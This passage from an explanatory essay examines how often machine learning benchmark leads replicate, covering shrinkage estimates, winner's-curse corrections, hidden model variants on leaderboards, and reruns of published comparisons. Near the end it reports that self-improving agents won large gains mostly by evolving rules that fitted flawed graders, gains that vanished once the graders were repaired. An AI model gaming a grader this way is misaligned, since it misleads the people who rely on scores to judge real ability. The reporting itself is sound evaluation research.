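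The largest recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, gives the clearest evidence that true effects are smaller than published ones. Its repeats had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects. If those effects had been accurate, nearly all of the repeats would have succeeded, but only about half did. The effect was smaller in the repeat for 80% of the papers. Luck in the original studies may not explain the whole decline, because the repeats also differed from them in other ways. The paper doesn't break down its main results by original p-value, so it doesn't give a replication rate for borderline findings.

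López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the 274 pairs of studies from that project using methods that correct for bias in the original studies. The combined estimates were much closer to the repeats' results than to the originals'. Effects can shrink even more in other fields. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) cites a 2021 project on preclinical cancer biology in which the median effect was 85% smaller in the repeats and 40% of 97 positive results replicated.

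Other researchers have tried to forecast replications with automated models. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the Center for Open Science ran in three rounds. In the first round, none of the 10 teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. In the second, all 15 teams beat it, and the claims that their models rated in the top fifth replicated about 78% of the time, compared with 33% for the bottom fifth. In the third, which covered 41 claims about health behaviour, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25, and the models were overconfident about the claims they rated most highly. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they are for each team's best model in each round, chosen after the outcomes were known. The models clearly have some predictive power, but they are not reliable enough to replace a calculation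 based on the p-value and the field.

### What the distribution might look like for benchmarks

No one appears to have published an estimate of the distribution of true effects for machine learning benchmarks. The value of τ from other fields can't simply be reused, because τ is the spread of true margins divided by the standard error, and benchmarks differ from human studies in both.

Benchmark experiments often have small standard errors, because adding 1,000 questions is much cheaper than adding 1,000 patients to a clinical trial. Using ten times as many questions makes τ 3.2 times larger. For models A and B, the paired test reduced the standard error from 1.82 points to 1.09, which raises τ by two thirds. Counting the variation between training runs then increased the standard error to 1.48 points, which lowers τ by about a quarter.

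The spread of true margins depends on what researchers compare. Models from different laboratories or years may differ by many points, but much everyday research tests small changes to one system, such as a new learning-rate schedule or a reworded prompt. Most of these changes probably affect the score very little.

The table applies the shrinkage formula to a result with p = 0.05 in two invented cases. True margins have a standard deviation of 0.5 points in the first, as they might for small changes to one system, and 3 points in the second, as they might for separately developed models. In both, the models differ on 11.8% of questions, as A and B do.

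| Questions | Lead at p = 0.05 | Replication probability, spread of 0.5 points | Replication probability, spread of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 points | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.31 | 0.49 |

With 200 questions, a small change needs a 4.8-point lead to be significant, almost ten times its usual true effect. A lead that large is nearly always luck. The 0.7-point lead on 10,000 questions is much smaller but far more likely to hold up. The table's figures for small changes are a little too pessimistic, because two versions of one system usually disagree on fewer questions, which makes the standard error smaller.

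If the spread of true margins is 0.5 points, A's estimated true lead is 0.4 points and its replication probability is 0.07. If the spread is 3 points, the estimated lead is 1.9 points and the replication probability is 0.45. The p-value is 0.043 in both cases, so judging whether the lead would replicate also depends heavily on whether B is an earlier version of A with one setting changed or a different model.

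The closest available evidence on small changes comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) estimated the distribution of true effects from 61 such tests. Four tests had clearly large effects, and the effects of the rest clustered around zero. If tuning a model is like tuning a website, most tweaks do almost nothing and a few matter a lot. But this is only an analogy, and user behaviour may be harder to change than a benchmark score.

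The simple formula works poorly for a distribution like that. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes shrinkage as a standard baseline for A/B tests, but warns that it assumes all the experiments share one distribution, which is often false. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested shrinkage on experiments at Meta that had been run twice. Shrinking every result towards one overall average pulled the real winners down too far. A hybrid method that also allowed for differences between individual experiments came closer to the results of the second run. In machine learning, a researcher could underestimate a real breakthrough in the same way by shrinking it as though it were a routine tweak.

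The true margins may also not be centred on zero. Suppose A is the successor to B, and earlier successors gained 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The formula for shrinkage towards an average other than zero gives an estimate between that average and the observed lead:

estimated true lead = (1 − s) × 3 + s × 2.2 = 2.4 points

Here τ is 2/1.09, or 1.84, so s is 0.77. The observed lead is now smaller than expected, so shrinkage raises the estimate of the true lead, and the replication probability is 0.57. A replication probability of one half can therefore be too low, but only if there is good evidence from before the experiment that a sizeable lead was likely. The hope that a new method will work is not such evidence.

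The best source for τ is the record of similar comparisons. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) recommends fitting the shrinkage factor to the actual effect sizes in a company's testing programme, so that the analyst doesn't choose it. A machine learning team can do this with a list of its past z-scores. If the true margins are centred on zero, the average squared z-score should be about 1 + τ², so:

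τ² = (average of z²) − 1

Suppose a team has 40 past comparisons and the average squared z-score is 3. Then τ² is 2 and the replication probability for A's lead is 0.32. Forty comparisons give only a rough estimate. The 95% range for τ² runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, which corresponds to replication probabilities from 0.17 to 0.38, all well below 0.52. If many of the comparisons share a baseline model or a set of questions, their errors are related and the range is wider.

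The list must include the comparisons that found no significant difference. If a team kept only its significant results, every squared z-score would be at least 3.84, and the formula would give a τ of at least 1.7 even if all the true margins were zero. Published papers have the same problem because they rarely report the variants that failed. Public leaderboards with question-level results avoid it, but an estimate of τ from them would describe random pairs of models. A typical paper compares a new method with the strongest available baseline, and those margins are probably smaller.

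## Allowing for selection of the best model or variant

The replication probabilities so far assume that A against B was the only comparison made. In practice, A may be the best of ten prompts or ten checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that a team tried on the same benchmark. The p-value for A against B is still 0.043, but a lead that large is much more likely to occur by chance at least once in ten attempts than in a single attempt.

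### The best of several variants

Suppose a team tries ten variants that are all exactly as good as B. Each has a 2.5% chance of beating B significantly. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one variant looks significantly better than B is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With 27 variants, the chance is about 50%.

If the team repeats the experiment with the winning variant, that variant has to beat B on new questions, where its earlier luck doesn't help. Its chance of a significant win is again 2.5%, however many variants the team tried. In the first experiment, the best of 27 such variants leads B by an average of 2.0 standard errors, or 2.2 points, which is the same as A's lead.

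Tests of real variants are rarely independent, because the variants usually answer the same questions and are all compared with B. If B happens to do badly on those questions, every variant's lead goes up. This alone gives any two leads a correlation of 0.5, even if the variants' scores are unrelated. Variants of one system also tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the correlation further. The table gives the chance that at least one variant with no true advantage looks significantly better than B.

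| Variants tried | Independent leads | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| 27 | 50% | 24% | 8% |

Similar variants count as fewer independent attempts, and 27 identical copies would count as one. But if a variant without a true advantage wins, a repeat of the experiment succeeds only 2.5% of the time, however correlated the variants are.

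The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of variants. If A was the best of ten, its p-value becomes 0.43. The correction is valid however correlated the variants' results are, but it is too strict when the variants are alike. Readers of a paper or leaderboard usually can't apply it because they don't know how many variants were tried.

### Variants tested in private

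The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers to their prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

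Arena, which runs the site, replied that any company may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as there is capacity. This answers the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores is inflated even if every company can try 27 times. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, the site marks scores when more than 10 models were tested in parallel before release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including permanently publishing every score and limiting private variants, such as to three per company at a time.

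*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows how to assess a published lead without knowing how many variants were tried. It calculates how many hidden variants there could have been with the lead still statistically significant. The calculation assumes that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the competitor, the case in which luck has the most scope. For a given number of variants, it gives the probability that the best of them would lead by at least the published margin. The answer is the largest number for which this probability is at most 5%.

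The answer also depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated, which outsiders can't observe. Yang and Chen therefore repeat the calculation for each possible value of the lowest correlation between any two variants and plot the results as a curve. A point at 0.56 and 17, for example, means that the lead holds up with as many as 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. They use the lowest correlation because one unusual variant among many near-copies may barely change the average, yet it gives the developer another chance at a lucky score.

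Their test is one-sided, so with no hidden variants a lead needs a z-score of only 1.645, which A's 2.03 exceeds. With 27 variants, the required z-score is 2.77 if the lowest correlation is 0.42 and 2.31 if it is 0.86, assuming a correlation of 0.50 between each variant and the competitor. On the 1,000-question benchmark, these thresholds correspond to leads of 3.0 and 2.5 points. Under the same assumptions, A's 2.2-point lead would pass with at most two variants at a correlation of 0.56 and at most five at 0.86.

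Even when the variants are public, their correlation is hard to determine. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one small model and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90. Leaderboards often average benchmarks with equal weight, however, and for that average the correlation was 0.46. GSM8K produced 91% of the sampling noise in the average, and the versions disagreed much more on it than on MMLU. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen assumed that a repeat would resample MMLU's 57 subjects instead of its individual questions.

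They then examined the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked model from a different provider. For 391 of these, the z-score was below 1.645 even before any correction for hidden variants, and the median z-score was 0.17. After correction for 27 hidden variants and a lowest correlation of 0.56, two of the other three leads were no longer statistically significant. The third, with a z-score of 3.26, was outside the range where the method works, but it remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead with a z-score of 3.01 remained significant after every correction.

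The audit's 391 failures are good evidence that neighbouring ranks on a crowded leaderboard mean very little, but they don't measure how often published leads are wrong. With nearly 400 models on one scale, most neighbours are almost tied, whereas a paper's lead over a chosen baseline is usually larger. Yang and Chen also stress that the figure of 27 comes from a different platform and is not an estimate of how many variants anyone tested for this one.

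### The winner's curse on a leaderboard

Selection inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if each company submits only one model. Each score is the model's true accuracy plus luck, and for a model chosen in advance the luck averages out to zero. But the top model is there partly because its luck was good. This is called the winner's curse, and it means that results picked for being the best, or for being significant, tend to overstate the true value.

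The effect is familiar in other fields. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) cites a review of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of them, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the remaining studies combined.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the winner's curse with two models whose true success rates on 500 tasks are 50% and 50.5%. The winner's score averages 51.5%, about 1.2 points above its true rate, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and the inflation is below 0.01 points. The inflation is larger when models are close and benchmarks are small.

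To correct for it, Xu and colleagues estimate how much the top score gains from sorting by re-creating the leaderboard many times from its own tasks. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep every model's result on each one.
2. Rank the models by their scores on these tasks.
3. Take the model that came first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
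4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller draw is noisier than the full benchmark.
6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the observed gaps between the top models are partly luck, and a draw of 500 tasks would give those gaps too much weight. In a smaller draw the noise is larger than the gaps, so nearly equal models change places more often. The second-ranked and lower models get similar corrections.

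Xu and colleagues applied this to a 27 February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software issues. Two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which lowers their scores to 78.3%. Each of the two came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier, meaning that the tasks could not clearly separate them.

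Newer models have since replaced the ones the leaders ran on, so the snapshot doesn't show which system is best now. It still illustrates how poorly 500 tasks distinguish close competitors. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a set of only 50 tasks.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should beat the old one by more than the estimated inflation. This threshold is rough, because they estimated the inflation for the leaders of February 2026 and the previous record-holder's score was inflated too. But an ordinary paired test supports a similar conclusion. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks. If two systems get different results on 50 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is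 about seven tasks, so a lead of four is well within the noise.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each of the 14 benchmarks into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after. Both figures are larger than they would be on a full benchmark, because halving the tasks raises the inflation by about 40%. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the leader's average error from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

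The correction is less reliable for an individual leaderboard. When one model is far ahead, it subtracts too much. In the example with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted 0.18 points although almost no correction was needed. It also accounts only for chance in which tasks are on the benchmark, not for hidden variants, models that have seen the tasks in training, or randomness in the models' answers.

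### When selection leaves the replication probability unchanged

Vu and Faridani prove that publication bias does not change the replication probability at a given p-value, if that probability is averaged over the distribution of true effects, as in the shrinkage formula. A p-value of 0.043 therefore need not be less trustworthy because someone picked it out from many others.

For example, of the 57 leads near 2.2 points that the laboratory observed in its 1,000 comparisons, about 20 would replicate, or 35%. If the laboratory published only one in ten of these leads, chosen only by p-value, about six would be published and about two of those would replicate, so the expected share would still be 35%. The share would also stay the same if the laboratory published all 57 and hid every nonsignificant result. This kind of selection affects how many results with each p-value reach the reader, but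 not the mix of true margins behind a given p-value.

The theorem implies that a low replication probability at p = 0.05 comes mainly from small true effects. Vu and Faridani give an example from economics. Studies using instrumental variables (a method for finding causes in observational data) show more signs of manipulated p-values than randomized trials do, but their estimated replication probability at p = 0.05 is higher because their samples are larger. Publication bias is still harmful, because readers see too many wins and the published leads are too large on average.

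Choosing the best of many variants is a somewhat different kind of selection, because it also depends on the other variants' results. Statisticians disagree about whether it calls for a correction. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes two views. One is that selection favours some data over others, so the analysis must allow for it. The other, the traditional Bayesian view, is that an estimate which already takes all the data into account needs no further adjustment.

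Yekutieli ran a simulation that helps settle when the second camp is right. Yekutieli drew 100,000 true effects from a known distribution, most of them close to zero, measured each once with random error, and calculated a 95% interval for each of the 932 most significant results. Intervals based on the known distribution contained the true effect 95.3% of the time, so they needed no correction. Intervals based on a uniform prior contained the true effect 95.1% of the time across all 100,000 effects, but only 65.4% of the time for the selected ones.

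The plug-in and predictive estimates also ignore the usual size of true margins, so they fail in the same way. Suppose a team tests 27 variants with independent errors, and the true margins have a standard deviation of one standard error (τ = 1). The best variant will typically have a z-score of about 2.8. The plug-in estimate is then 0.81, but the shrinkage formula gives 0.33, which is correct however many variants the team tried. If none of the variants has a true advantage, τ is zero and the formula gives 0.025, the correct value.

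A long search therefore needs no separate penalty if the distribution of true effects covers everything the team tried, including the variants it never reported. If a researcher instead took τ = 2 from the leads in published papers, when the true value for the small changes that teams test is 0.5, the replication probability for A's lead would come out at 0.40 instead of 0.08.

The proof also assumes that a result is equally publishable whichever method it favours. In machine learning, however, a paper normally appears only if the new method wins. The reasoning still works, but the distribution should describe the new method's true margin over the baseline, including cases where the new method is worse.

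### When selection does change it

The theorem requires a single test of each true margin, with the p-value computed honestly from that test. A team can violate this by testing the same two models on fresh sets of 1,000 questions until A wins significantly, then reporting only the last test. Any two models will eventually produce a significant result this way, however close they are.

In the laboratory example, a lead of 2.2 points had a 35% chance of replicating with one test per pair. If the laboratory reruns each test until it is significant, a reported lead of 2.2 points has about a 10% chance, although the p-value is 0.043 in both cases. Most of the pairs with a small true lead, which a single test would have filtered out, now reach significance. Yekutieli makes the same distinction more generally, saying that selection does no harm when a new true effect is drawn for each result, but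 does when the true effect stays fixed and only the data change.

Nudging a p-value just below the significance threshold matters much less. Vu and Faridani consider a researcher who reports 0.049 when the real p-value is 0.06. The replication probability is that of a result with p = 0.06, which is almost the same as for p = 0.049.

Tuning on the test questions inflates the lead more. Suppose a team starts with B and tries a series of tweaks, keeping only those that raise the score. Each tweak changes the result on a different set of 20 questions and is as likely to break an answer as to fix it, so none is a true improvement. About 41% of the tweaks raise the score, by 4.3 questions on average. After ten rounds, the tuned model leads B by about 18 questions, or 1.8 points, and its z-score is typically about 1.9, close to the significance threshold. After 20 rounds, the z-score is about 2.7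 (p = 0.007).

Choosing the best of 20 separate tweaks to B would give a z-score of only about 1.9. Tuning is worse because the lucky gains from each round add up. If the team formally tests only the final model against B, the p-value will look like the result of a single attempt. Correcting for the number of variants does not fully solve this. Yang and Chen state that their guarantee covers any way of choosing from a fixed set of variants, but not variants that a team creates in response to benchmark scores.

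When variants share errors, a variant's own p-value no longer contains all the relevant information. Suppose A is the best of ten variants of one system. If the other nine are no better than B, that is a reason to doubt A's lead, since variants of one system usually have similar true margins over B. Yekutieli describes a case of this kind, which Senn worked out for a group of related drugs. The estimate for the best drug depends on how many other drugs there were and on their average result, but not on whether it was chosen for being the best.

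If the shared part is luck, the adjustment can go the other way. When B scores low by chance on these 1,000 questions, all ten variants tend to lead it. If the other nine variants do not lead B, A's 2.2-point lead is less likely to be due to bad luck for B. The same nine results can so count for or against A, depending on whether the variants share their true margins or their errors. A reader who sees only A's p-value can't make either adjustment.

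A test on questions that played no part in building or choosing A avoids these problems. If the team runs A against B once on 1,000 such questions and reports the result whatever it is, the p-value has its usual meaning, however long the search for A was.

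## What happened when machine learning comparisons were run again

When researchers have rerun machine learning comparisons, leads of a few points have often shrunk, vanished or changed sign, while large leads have usually held. This pattern is consistent with the replication formulas, but it is a weak test of them because the original papers rarely reported a p-value to compare with the outcome. The reruns also differed in what they resampled, and this partly affected the results.

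In 2018, Henderson and colleagues reported that randomness in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, made published improvements hard to interpret. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes this finding and an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results. Bouthillier and colleagues showed in 2021 that the choice of data and hyperparameters also affects results.

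### New answers from the same models

The rerun that takes the least compute asks the same models the same questions again. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* with nine small models that various teams had trained to solve mathematics problems. They ran each model 20 times, changing only the random seed. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, a model's score could differ by up to 15 points from run to run.

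They then checked published claims by averaging ten runs on the small benchmarks, with the same software for every model. Seven of the models were versions of R1-Distill that their developers had trained further with reinforcement learning to try to improve accuracy. Only DeepScaleR clearly beat R1-Distill across benchmarks. Two others made modest gains, and four made no statistically significant gain, including all three versions of Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%.

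Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, did much better. All six models trained this way beat the standard Qwen model of the same size on AIME 2024, by 5 to 41 points. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when it started from a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. So the claims that failed were mostly small improvements to a model that was already good at the task.

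AI agents that write software also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two sets of tools and two temperatures each, and ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. On one task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (pieces of words), but then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

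The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If two agents run once each, this variation alone gives the gap between their scores a standard error of 2.1 points, so an agent that is truly 2 points better would score lower 17% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures are for repeats on the same 500 tasks, and a repeat on new tasks would need more runs.

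Most pairs of models are further apart than this. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Nine of the single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, but only three closely matched models changed places. After two runs, their test could confirm the order of 41 of the 45 pairs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications, shows the same pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models whose scores differed by 0.001 each varied by about 0.025 between runs, while the gaps between tiers of models were at least 0.05.

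### New training runs

A result that holds when the same model generates new answers can still change when the model is retrained. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to reason in Greek. Across three training runs, changing only the random seed shifted results by more than any change in data or recipe that the developers tested. However, all three models always reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning barely differed.

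An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, based its main claim on one training run that scored 0 out of 14. The claim failed when the researchers ran the same training update with five seeds. Scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, a wider range than the whole effect in the draft.

Some small leads hold up when the experiment is repeated. *SD-Search* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Its developers retrained it and two rivals with five seeds each. SD-Search averaged 42.8% and beat one rival, which averaged 40.4%, on every seed. Each method's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across seeds, so the 2.4-point lead is 4.7 standard errors from zero. This lead is barely larger than model A's 2.2-point lead over B, but the evidence for it is far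 stronger. The other rival scored 42.9%, so SD-Search had no lead over it to replicate.

### Agents that keep small improvements

Researchers increasingly let AI agents run experiments. A language model proposes changes to an agent's instructions, a program tests each version on a benchmark, and the version with the higher score becomes the new starting point. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven such methods in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, using 1,030 independent runs and over 2.1 million test attempts.

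They retested every intermediate version from 16 runs on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, using the same tasks and testing each version eight times per task. The original runs had tested each version once. The original scores showed the agents gaining 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the retests the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The loop had kept versions that scored well by luck, round after round, as in the earlier example where 20 useless tweaks added up to a significant lead.

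The loop had good changes available but failed to identify them. Zeng and colleagues tested 100 candidate instructions 16 times on each of ten tasks. Choosing the best candidate for each task raised the success rate by 3.4 points more than luck alone would have. But when they picked the better of two candidates from a single test, they were right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

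Zeng and colleagues also collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run of the method. In Zeng and colleagues' own experiments, the typical standard deviation of a single run ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points across benchmarks. When each method is run once, the standard error of the lead is √2 times as large, or 2.4 to 5.8 points, so a 3.4-point lead has a z-score of only 0.6 to 1.4. Even if the true lead were 3.4 points, a repeat with one run per method would be significant only 8% to 29% of the time.

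Many published leads of this size would therefore fall short of even a borderline p = 0.05 if tested with the right standard error, so we shouldn't be surprised when they fail to hold up. On Terminal-Bench, a comparison with one run per method picked the best of four methods 33% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On the other three benchmarks it did so 51% to 73% of the time, so single runs can be informative on some benchmarks.

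Improvements also get smaller as an automated search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed logs from a system that tries to improve on published methods. In the first two rounds, 70% of its changes raised the score, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% did, by 0.3% on average. Calculations of replication probability should therefore assume smaller true effects for late gains than for early ones.

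A good score may be due to the idea itself or to one program that happened to implement it well. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared programs that research agents had selected with new implementations of the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher. This evidence is weak because it comes from a secondary comparison and none of the four main tests was significant.

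A careful test can show that a small improvement is real. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that carries out tasks in rooms edited itself, and its developers first tested the edit with eight seeds per task. Almost all of the variation between tasks turned out to be noise. The developers then fixed a test plan in advance, drew 48 new seeds per task and ran the test once. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the original completed 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (p < 0.0001).

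### New test questions

The best-known evidence that model comparisons hold up comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models largely stayed the same.

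The order can survive such a drop because models tend to get the same images wrong, so the gaps between them are measured much more precisely than the scores, as with models A and B. If two models get different results on 10% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.3 points. The models also spanned years of progress, so most gaps were many standard errors wide. The result suggests that leads of several points on large test sets hold up, but it doesn't show whether near ties do.

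The AIME mathematics competition has new problems every year, so it provides a smaller test. The table shows the gains over R1-Distill, in points, that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the four models with the largest gains in 2024.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 |

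All four gains kept their sign, but three shrank considerably. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older benchmarks. Chance could also explain much of the shrinkage, because these four models are the ones that did best in 2024, and replacing 30 problems with 30 others can easily move a gain by a few points. Rerunning a model on the same problems is not enough to show that its gain will hold on new ones. STILL-3's 6-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors over ten runs on the 2024 problems, yet most of it disappeared on the 2025 problems.

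The closest evidence on near ties comes from rescoring models on different selections of existing questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored hundreds of models on half of the questions in each of five benchmarks, choosing questions that did not favour particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, among models of similar ability. The overall rankings barely changed, and at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But 31% to 47% of pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped.

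Some of those swaps happened because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one. When Zheng and Yang picked comparable halves at random, 11% to 25% of the near-tied pairs swapped on four of the benchmarks. On the fifth, WinoGrande, 35% swapped, about as many as with the special selection. The special selection therefore caused many extra swaps on the other four benchmarks but not on WinoGrande.

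New questions would probably reverse more near ties than a random half of the original questions does, because the questions in that half already contributed to the original ranking. Model B would lead model A, the original leader, on about 2% of random halves of the 1,000 questions. B would lead 8% of the time on 1,000 new questions, according to the predictive formula.

### Stronger baselines

A method can also lose its lead when someone improves the older method it beat. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues mention several cases in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). Melis and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs, an older type of language network, outperformed newer designs when properly regularized, that is, kept from memorizing their training data. The same year, Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that newer versions of GANs, a type of image generator, consistently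 beat the original from 2014.

*Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction* (Patel, 2026) gives a recent example from a narrow field, predicting which road segments will have crashes. Models are scored by the share of crashes that happen on the 20% of segments they rank riskiest. An earlier paper had reported 72.6% for a neural network and 45.0% for a simple average of past crashes. But its data covered a single year, so the average could use at most one year of past crashes.

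Patel rebuilt the network for three London boroughs and compared it with a simple ranking of segments by their number of past crashes. With about eight years of crash records, the ranking scored 83.9% and the rebuilt network scored 66.6%. Patel's own improved network scored 80.1%, which was not significantly different from the ranking with five years of records. A longer history had a much smaller effect in data from Delaware, about 5 points at the same threshold, so the size of the London result may be unusual.

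Readers could not have detected this problem from a replication probability, because a 28-point lead over a weak baseline would be significant in nearly every repeat that used the same baseline.

### New teams

Gundersen and colleagues set out to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They skipped eight that required new data or special hardware and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. The table shows the results for those 22, grouped by what the original authors had shared.

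| Outcome | Code and data shared | Only data shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Partly reproduced | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Different result | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| No result | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The team got no result for 13 of the 30 papers, including eight it never started. The missing results are not evidence that those papers' findings were wrong. Of the other 17 papers, 11 reproduced at least partly and six produced results that contradicted the original. For five of those six, the team did not have the original code and wrote its own, so the mistake could be in either version.

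That count is generous, because a single matching experiment was enough for a partial success, and the team completed every experiment for only three papers. The team also reused the original datasets wherever it could, so the study measures how well researchers document and share their work and provides little evidence about the chance that a lead would hold on new data.

AI agents can now attempt to reproduce published results on a larger scale. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one specific number from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent at each difficulty level succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 15% of those without code.

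These figures are not replication rates, because an agent can fail to reproduce a result that would hold up. Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the first group of papers came with everything the agents needed, and every agent still failed on most of them. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The four agents did not include the strongest models available, so better agents might reproduce many more of these papers.

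### Failures that more data would not prevent

Some leads are repeatable but mean less than they seem to. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains they could find for self-improving agents, many of them between 10 and 40 points. Adding only the evolved rule that seemed most responsible to the original agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Often the rule just told the agent to write its answers in the only format that the grader accepted. When the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Rerunning the original comparisons with the flawed graders would easily have replicated the gains.

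Small leads can also depend on how the answers are graded. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared a system of five cooperating agents with a simpler one on 100 questions about Korean policy reports. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system led by 0.23 for completeness, and human raters agreed. Its lead for correctness was 0.06 when the grader saw a record of how the system reached its answer, and −0.01 when the grader saw only the answers. When a different language model wrote the answers, the lead for correctness was −0.12. The intervals around the 0.06 lead included zero, so there was never good evidence for an advantage in correctness.

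Hardware and software can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's average score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score unchanged and moved another's by 4.5 points. A new team may therefore fail to reproduce a 2-point lead because its hardware or software is different.

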